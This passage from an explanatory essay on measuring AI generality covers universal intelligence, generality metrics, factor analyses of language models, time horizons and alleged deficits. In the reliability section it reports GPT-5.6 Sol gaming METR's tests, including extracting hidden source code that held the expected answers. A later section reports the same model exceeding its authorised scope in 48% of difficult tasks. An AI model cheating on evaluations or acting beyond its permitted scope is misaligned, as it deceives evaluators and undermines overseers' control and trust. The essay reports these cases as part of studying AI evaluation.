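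| Environment | Program length | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins that always land heads | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fair coins | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.141** | **0.001** |

The learner's score is 0.9/8 + 0.45/16 = 0.141, which is 144 times the chess computer's. A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits, so chess would count for even less. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. But the formula is a weighted average, so strengths offset weaknesses. A system could fail completely in a complicated environment, such as an office, and its score would barely drop.

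Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, is not computable. A tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method exists for determining which programs will eventually finish running. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to avoid this problem by approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

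Even an exact calculation would depend on the reference machine, because program lengths vary between machines, just as they vary between programming languages. Legg and Hutter thought this mattered little, because any machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length. But each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a fixed number of extra bits can change the scores greatly. Suppose the reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit and each coin game takes 10 bits more than before. The chess computer now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.0001.

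Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score from nearly one end of the scale to the other. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none. If the reference machine gives that environment a weight of 0.999, an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can therefore score almost zero on another. A similar environment, which punishes any departure from a chosen behaviour, can give a score close to the maximum to an agent that does nothing.

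Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine does not settle which standard machine to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Universal intelligence therefore has the same difficulty as any battery of tests, because someone has to choose the weights, and an uneven system's score depends on them.

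### A metric based on difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure of generality that testers can calculate with only a set of tasks and a difficulty for each one. A system is fully general by this measure if it solves every task up to some difficulty, however low. An assistant that could do a wide range of simple tasks and nothing harder would be very general but not very capable.

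Suppose two systems take a mathematics test that is half algebra and half geometry. The questions run from 0 to 4 in difficulty, with equal numbers in each band. System A can do both subjects but struggles as the questions get harder. System B solves every geometry question and no algebra.

| Difficulty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 50% |
| 2–3 | 20% | 50% |
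| 3–4 | 0% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves, the measures are:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. For System A it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 2, and for System B it is 4 × 0.5 = 2. M weights each success rate by difficulty, taken as the middle of each band, and is 2.2 for System A and 4 for System B. The spreads are therefore √0.4 = 0.63 and √4 = 2, and the generalities are their reciprocals, 1.58 and 0.5.

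System B's success on hard questions lowers its generality because the two systems have equal capability, so for every extra hard question System B solves, it misses an easier one. A system that solved everything below difficulty 2 and nothing above it would have a spread of zero and infinite generality.

Unlike the jaggedness index, this metric doesn't need human scores if the tester can measure difficulty another way. It also applies to one system at a time. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used it on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs worked on sequences of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard sequences but missed easy ones that followed a different kind of pattern. People can be uneven in this way too. Of 496 people who solved mazes, 13% did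 worse on easy mazes than on hard ones.

High generality helps in placing a system at a level because it makes the system predictable. If a fully general system can solve a task, it can solve every easier one. Prunty and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the metric, argue that knowing a high jumper reliably clears two metres helps more in predicting the next jump than knowing the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts. They also argue that a less capable system with predictable failures can be much easier to put to use than a more accurate one with unpredictable failures.

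The metric is only as reliable as the measure of difficulty it uses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers by species. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general under another (0.11). The invented example is even more sensitive to this choice. If the tester rates all the geometry questions between 0 and 2 in difficulty and all the algebra questions between 2 and 4, System B solves everything up to 2 and nothing beyond. Its generality then rises from 0.5 to infinity, even though its answers are the same.

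This is a serious problem for AI, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a machine. If testers measure difficulty by how many AI systems solve a task, a weakness that every system shares will make the task look hard rather than the systems narrow. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, for example from the size of a maze or the number of things to remember. Nobody has an equally simple measure for writing a legal brief, and the closest substitute is probably Zhou and colleagues' ratings of what each question demands.

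The metric also does not distinguish a specialist from an erratic system. A system that got a random half of the questions right at every difficulty would have exactly the same generality as System B. A tester still needs the profile to see which subject is missing.

### The general factor in people and language models

Psychologists study generality by comparing many test-takers. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The general factor derived from these correlations usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

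Chollet compares the general factor in human intelligence to physical fitness. If people took a wide range of athletic tests, their results would correlate, and the common factor would correspond to being fit. Yet even the fittest person cannot fly or breathe underwater. A general factor among people therefore doesn't show that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense.

The first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. It interpreted them as comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so an improvement in one ability can come with a loss in another. With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the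 data poorly by the usual standards.

Ilić and Gignac analyzed far more models and found a strong general factor. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on the 12 tests, which covered reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge, were positively correlated for every pair of tests. They had expected four separate abilities below the general factor but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence", partly because none of the tests covered spatial ability.

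More recently, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of mostly reasoning puzzles.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, explaining 82% of the variation together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor explaining 65.6%, plus a smaller one |
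| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | One with 72% of the shared variation, or two of similar size, depending on the analysis |

### Why a general factor does not make any one model general

It is tempting to conclude that language models are more general than people, since their scores correlate more strongly. But a general factor describes how the members of a group differ. It doesn't describe any one of them. Suppose three models have these percentiles among people:

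| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Learning a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 70 | 40 | 5 |
| Large | 90 | 60 | 5 |

Scores in mathematics and writing correlate perfectly across the three models, so one factor explains all the variation between them. But every model is very uneven, and the largest is at the 90th percentile in one ability and the 5th in another. The third test has no effect on the factor because all three models do equally badly on it, and factor analysis leaves out any ability that every model lacks.

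Differences in models' size and training can produce a general factor by themselves. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, scores in reading, arithmetic and drawing would all correlate, because the older children would do better at everything. The language models in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues varied even more, from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the larger ones did better on all three of the study's factors.

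Kearns tested how much of the correlation could be explained by model size. After subtracting the score that each model's size would predict, the average correlation fell substantially, from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as strong as the correlation among people. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect training effort, since the number of parameters doesn't measure how much data a developer used or how good it was.

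Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When the analysis included size, two factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variation replaced the one with 72%. But this analysis also related ability to score with an S-shaped curve instead of the usual straight line. Using the curve without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the curve, not because size was included.

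Overlap between tests also strengthens the factor. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one collection of exam questions, MMLU, and their three tests of knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Adding more such tests would make the factor look stronger without showing that the models could do anything else. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated their result, but argue that similarity is probably not the whole explanation, because people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

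### How much one scale can predict

A single scale can still be useful, even if it doesn't measure generality. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models that took different tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

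Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

Such scales predict scores on whole benchmarks better than results on individual tasks. Kearns reports that Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied 77 models on seven benchmarks and found that one dimension captured about 80% of the variation in scores, while three captured 96.7%. They then used the three dimensions to forecast stronger models' performance on other, more complex tasks from the results of weaker models. In the Harbor-Index study, a single dimension explained much less of the variation across individual tasks than across benchmarks.

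Kearns ran a stricter test, taking one set of puzzles at a time, fitting each method to the lower 80% of the scores on that set and using it to predict the top 20%. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, on a transformed scale. Two other methods also used the models' results on the other 18 sets, summarised in five dimensions. A version of Ruan and colleagues' method reduced the error to 1.47, and Kearns's own method reduced it to 1.16, but the difference between these two could easily be due to chance. Even with Kearns's method, predictions for some abilities were much worse than the average, with errors ranging from 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 on questions about the timing of events.

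A tester can use those misses to look for weaknesses. If a model scores 30% on a benchmark where its position on the scale predicts 70%, the ability being tested deserves a closer look. But this only finds weaknesses that other models don't share. When every model does badly on a benchmark, the method rates the benchmark as difficult, even if most people would find it easy. Finding a weakness that all the models share requires human scores on the same benchmark.

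## Missing abilities said to keep language models off any general level

Some critics argue that language models share weaknesses so basic that none of them belongs on a general level, however well they do elsewhere. A tester can use such a claim if it is about something people can typically do and the models cannot. Some of these claims were once true but are now out of date. In 2023, for example, Morris and colleagues put the leading chatbots on the lowest general level partly because the chatbots were weak at mathematics.

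| Alleged deficit | Position in late 2026 | Does added software help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory and learning from experience | Still stands, but is no longer total | Partly |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Overtaken | Yes, by retaining the model's reasoning |
| Reliability on long tasks | Still stands, but is shrinking | Yes, where software can check the work |
| Not making up facts | Unclear | Partly |
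| Perception, physical action and models of the world | Weakening for work on a screen, still stands for physical work | Physical work also needs a robot |
| Taste, judgement and noticing mistakes | Still stands | Only a little so far |
| Understanding | No score can settle it | No |

### Lasting memory and learning from experience

A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. After that, it can use what a user tells it only while the information is in its input, unless the harness saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a critical deficit. Their tests of memory storage include applying a user's corrections unprompted over time, recalling the gist of a film, and carrying out a procedure when given only its name. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests.

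People also get better at a job by doing it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems do the same. It gives each system series of related problems in six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategy games. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names reveal little, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

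A strong model could do well on such a series without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem:

Gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the 60 points it could still have earned, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of earlier problems in its input, gained 25.4%. When the same model had to keep its own notes, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Many systems also failed to correct early mistakes about the database after feedback exposed them.

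These results show that language models can learn from experience but miss most of the possible improvement. They also suggest that memory software has not yet solved the problem, since the best method was to keep everything in the input. That method stops working when the input is full. The study tested models from the first half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better. Gain also compares a system only with itself, so a tester would have to give people the same series to show that a system learns more slowly than they do.

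GPT-6 Astra shows signs of the same weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, describes how Astra invented its own shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games but discarded it after use, so it could not build on it in later tasks.

A capability level describes a whole system, so a product that saves notes and uses them well should get credit for remembering. Saved notes can plausibly be enough for remembering a user's preferences or the plot of a film. It is much less certain that they can replace a month's practice at a job, so a tester should test that separately.

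### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

Chollet's argument that skill at familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence led many people to suspect that language models mostly repeat solutions from their training data. This suspicion was reasonable in 2023. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, which use problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, but GPT-5 later scored 70%. Astra has since nearly completed the games in ARC-AGI-3, given a harness that retains its reasoning. It usually needed fewer moves than the typical person who finished, although according to Huxiu, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that eventually solved the games would do so clumsily.

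AI has solved large problems as well as puzzle games, but its solutions must be checked to see whether they are new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems, then deleted the post when the mathematician who maintained the list pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten other open problems, with proofs that a computer could check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. No model could have copied that proof, because no earlier proof existed, so the claim that language models cannot solve unfamiliar problems is no longer tenable.

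A narrower objection is that language models need too much data to learn. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better, a standard that people also fail to meet. The Levels of AGI ladder ranks systems by what they can do, so the amount of training data they needed doesn't lower their level. Inefficient learning would matter in a subject with little written material, and a tester could look for it by giving people and systems the same short introduction to an invented subject.

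### Reliability

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because they write one piece of text at a time. If each step has a probability e of an error that the model cannot recover from, the chance of completing n steps without such an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would complete 1,000 steps correctly only 37% of the time.

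The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never corrects itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. At even one lasting error per million lines, the proof would almost certainly have contained a mistake. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can try again. LeCun's argument therefore applies best to long tasks in which nothing alerts the model to its errors.

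The best-known measurements of reliability come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed four times in five. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the model itself usually takes much less. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

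METR fits a curve to each model's results. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon for any success rate p is:

Horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour. With a steepness of 0.6, the formula roughly reproduces both figures and also gives horizons for stricter requirements.

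| Success rate required | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated from the curve, not measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder in the way METR assumes, so the drop from 12 hours to about 70 minutes reflects a real difference in difficulty.

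The size of the drop is less certain. In METR's note, altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Changing the results of a few easy tasks therefore cut the gap between the two horizons from tenfold to less than fivefold.

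Much of a model's apparent unreliability at these horizons comes from which tasks it can do, rather than from random success and failure. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. The horizons also don't measure human reliability, because METR generally bases a task's length on the people who completed it, so a tester cannot conclude from these figures that a model is less reliable than a person.

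Huxiu gives Astra's horizons as 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are so close to METR's for Opus 4.6 that someone may have attached them to the wrong model. Astra's 50% horizon is probably much longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, which had been unreliable above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, and Astra's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be about four hours.

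Cheating makes some models hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

Results from real work are much lower than projections based on METR's trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such projections with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. One projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the projections to the models the companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The projections are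 not METR's measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most work, which often depends on other people and has no automatic test of success.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports other results from OpenAI that support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. An average over such different kinds of work is a poor guide to how far to trust the agents with any one kind.

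### Making up facts

Language models sometimes present invented facts as true, which is called confabulation or "hallucination". Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a failure to retrieve what the model knows. Marcus also worries about it, and two tasks in his bet with Brundage depend on avoiding it.

A test of confabulation has to count wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that ordinary tests encourage models to make things up, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. OpenAI published an example using two of its small models on a set of factual questions:

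| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. A tester can correct this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

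Those models are now old, and it is less clear how often the newest ones confabulate. Mollick checked a long course built by Claude Fable 5.2 and found no major mistakes, but that is only one project. People misremember too, so a tester needs to know how often people give confident wrong answers to the same questions.

Web search helps with published facts, and a tester should count it when assigning a level to a system that includes it. It does not help when the answer is not online or when the system misreports what it found.

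### Perception, physical action and models of the world

LeCun argues more broadly that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. A child learns from such experience that objects fall and that things still exist when out of sight.

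LeCun wants AI to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how different actions would change it. He thinks such a model should predict the important features of a scene and ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. A system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of possible actions. His favourite evidence that language models lack this ability is that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

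The comparison with a child is suggestive, but it does not show that a machine needs the same kind of data. People born blind receive none of that visual information and still develop general intelligence. Language models now also train on images and sound. GPT-4 scored 0% for vision on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5 scored 40%.

Current models can do a lot of work that requires seeing a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also worked out rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan, which is what LeCun says a world model is for. But those games use a small grid where nothing moves until the player does. A kitchen is much harder to predict, so success on a grid is weak evidence that a system could work in one.

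A language model's lack of physical skills affects its level only under a definition that includes physical work, such as OpenAI's. A company could connect the model to a robot, but the level would then apply to the robot and its software together.

### Taste, judgement and noticing mistakes

Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use to teach a model to choose a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to judge.

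METR's November update tested this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result is more helpful for assigning a level because it includes a human baseline. The first mainly shows that the models fall short of specialists, since many people would also fail to design a test that METR's staff found useful.

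Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division of labour fits the claim that models lack judgement but doesn't test it, since a company might keep those decisions for people even if a model could make them well.

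The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, so an ordinary person might also fail to meet this standard.

Some failures of judgement are more basic. Huxiu reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. Many new shops lose money, so the loss alone proves little, but one would expect an ordinary manager to notice unpaid rent. Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 suggest that a much newer model can still miss faults in its own work that it can fix once someone points them out.

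Models have become better at stopping or asking questions when they should. In an OpenAI demonstration, an earlier model spent over 13 minutes building a job-hunting website for someone changing careers, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI also tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI chose both examples, but they are relevant because they concern decisions a model makes before anyone corrects it.

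The usual software remedy is a second agent that criticises the first one's work. These critics can rate work too highly, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did. A tester could measure self-correction by asking a system to review its own finished work. The tester would then count how many of the faults found by human experts the system identifies, and how many of the faults it reports aren't real.

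### Understanding and meaning

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could pass any test of conversation without understanding a word. He imagined himself in a room, knowing no Chinese but answering Chinese questions by matching symbols to the rules in a rulebook. A Chinese speaker would find his replies perfect. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. One standard reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and room understands Chinese, even if the person does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

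Test scores can't settle this dispute, because Searle grants that the answers are perfect. His conclusion may matter for other questions about AI, but it doesn't affect a system's level on a scale of performance.

Other arguments about meaning do make predictions. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. They argued that it could not learn what the words mean, because it never sees the things they refer to. They predicted that it might manage small talk but would have no useful answer if an islander asked how to fight off a bear with sticks. Current language models can give sensible advice about many kinds of situations they have never experienced. This counts against the prediction, but someone who accepts that can still maintain that the models do not understand their own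 advice.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of training. He told Musser that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as of grammar, so mastering language gives a model a much broader range of abilities. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and some who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Testing a language model on those abilities can show whether it has them, whichever account of understanding is correct.

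## Whether a single missing ability should be decisive

A system that cannot learn from experience lacks an ability that people have. To conclude from this that the system isn't general, a critic also has to assume that nothing could be general without that ability, whatever else it can do. Critics often leave this assumption unstated.

### The case that language models already qualify

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, rejected the idea that a single missing ability should be decisive. In a comment in *Nature*, they concluded that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and explain this in terms of breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and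 creative work) and depth (doing well in those areas). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they consider any exact threshold arbitrary and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

In the University of California's account of the comment, Johnson lists what they think general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond any person's. They held that leading models could already converse like people and solve expert-level problems in several fields. The models had not made revolutionary scientific discoveries, but few people do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later strengthened the case that models have depth, but it didn't answer critics who say that they lack particular abilities.

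Chen and colleagues answer many of those critics one by one. The replies in the last column come from readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site.

| Alleged requirement | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body, and what matters may be learning from feedback, not moving |
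| Goals of its own | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked a question | A general system should form new goals in new situations |
| A model of the world | Predicting what would happen in different circumstances is enough | This ignores Searle's argument that correct answers don't show understanding |
| Not making up facts | People have false memories and biases too | A professor can say roughly where their own answers are weak |
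| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one | A child who learns a language from much less data may be learning in a different way |

Several of these answers are counterexamples. One generally intelligent person who can barely move, such as Stephen Hawking, is enough to refute the claim that nothing can be general without movement. Hawking grew up able to move normally, so a critic could still say that a mind needs a working body to develop. That would matter to someone trying to build an AGI, but a level describes what a finished system can do.

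The oracle example is less convincing because it is imaginary. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, objects that such cases may show intelligence without showing *general* intelligence.

Each counterexample also involves the loss of only one ability. Hawking could barely move, but he could see, remember his work and choose his own problems. Losing several abilities could matter more, just as a company might survive losing any one of its five suppliers but fail if it lost them all. Another reader, David Duffy, compares language models to people with various neurological conditions, including the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome, and doesn't think these conditions rule out general intelligence. That is plausible for each condition separately, but much less clear for someone who had all of them.

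### The case for a veto

Abilities depend on one another, so lacking one can impair a system far more than its weight in a test battery suggests. Fourati points out that human reasoning relies on working memory and that learning relies on long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of following a film, which requires hearing, vision and working memory.

A missing ability can rule out a larger share of jobs than of tasks, because each job combines many tasks. Suppose every job has 20 essential tasks, and one task in ten requires something the worker learned in an earlier week. A system that cannot retain what it learns could still do 90% of all tasks. But if the tasks that need memory are spread randomly across jobs, only 0.9²⁰ of jobs, or about 12%, contain none of them. The system would pass a test of "most tasks" but be unable to hold most jobs. In real jobs, a colleague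 can take over a task or two, so the system could hold more jobs than this calculation suggests, but the share could still be far below 90%.

Being unable to learn is a stronger reason to deny a system a capability level than most other gaps, because learning is how a system acquires its other abilities. An employee who forgot each day's work overnight would have to ask every morning who the clients were, and would repeat mistakes the manager had already corrected. No amount of initial training would prepare them for everything that changed afterwards.

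In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that the limitations of current systems are "central rather than peripheral". They argue that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to define, judge and correct their work. They cite a study in which people and models often agreed about how reliable a news source was. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. A test that counted only matching answers would not detect this difference.

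Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite small economic gains from AI, but those depend on how companies use it as well as on what it can do. They also discount AI's solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, partly because some of those problems were obscure, an objection that does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes 23 requirements, based on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Each has to be something any general intelligence would need, rather than something people happen to have. That is the right test for whether a single missing ability should be decisive, but it is hard to apply when people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* describes cooperation as the foundation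 of human intelligence, not an "optional add-on". Even if human intelligence could not have arisen without cooperation, a machine might get many of the benefits by training on what cooperating people wrote.

### What amnesia and blindness show

Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ remained above average. Over several days, he also got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he couldn't remember practising. Few people would deny that he had general intelligence. But he depended on others for the rest of his life, and after six months of simple assembly work at a rehabilitation centre, he could not describe the job.

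His case suggests that people don't consider lasting memory part of what "intelligence" means, but that most jobs require it. He could also draw on more than two decades of ordinary life, much as a language model draws on its training.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, gives a reason not to treat a machine's missing ability like one a person has lost through brain damage. Feser defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. On this view, abilities such as mathematics follow from intelligence, though brain damage can block them. An injured person would still have the underlying intelligence, whereas a machine with the same weakness may never have had it. A reader of Feser's blog objected that injury can block abstract reasoning too. In any case, a blocked ability and an absent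 one produce the same test score, so the distinction doesn't affect a system's level.

Blindness is much less of an obstacle to work. Blind people work as lawyers, programmers and scientists, using hearing, touch and tools such as screen readers, which turn text into speech or braille. They still can't do some tasks, such as driving an ordinary car. Their success shows that other senses and tools can supply much of the information that sight provides, but we can't conclude from it that a system could manage with no senses at all, because blind people still learn about space through touch and movement.

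One way to test whether an ability is essential is to take away whatever makes up for its absence. A blind lawyer without a screen reader could still argue a case but would struggle with a box of printed documents. Molaison could not have lived safely for long without carers.

Who provides the help also matters. A screen reader is the lawyer's own equipment, whereas Molaison's carers did much of the remembering for him. Similarly, a memory store in the harness is part of the AI system, but a user who has to remind the system what it did last week is not, so a tester should not credit the system with the user's memory.

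### Meaning, need and substitutes

People who disagree about whether one missing ability should be decisive often mix up three questions: whether the definition of "general" includes that ability, whether the tasks that matter require it, and whether another component can supply it.

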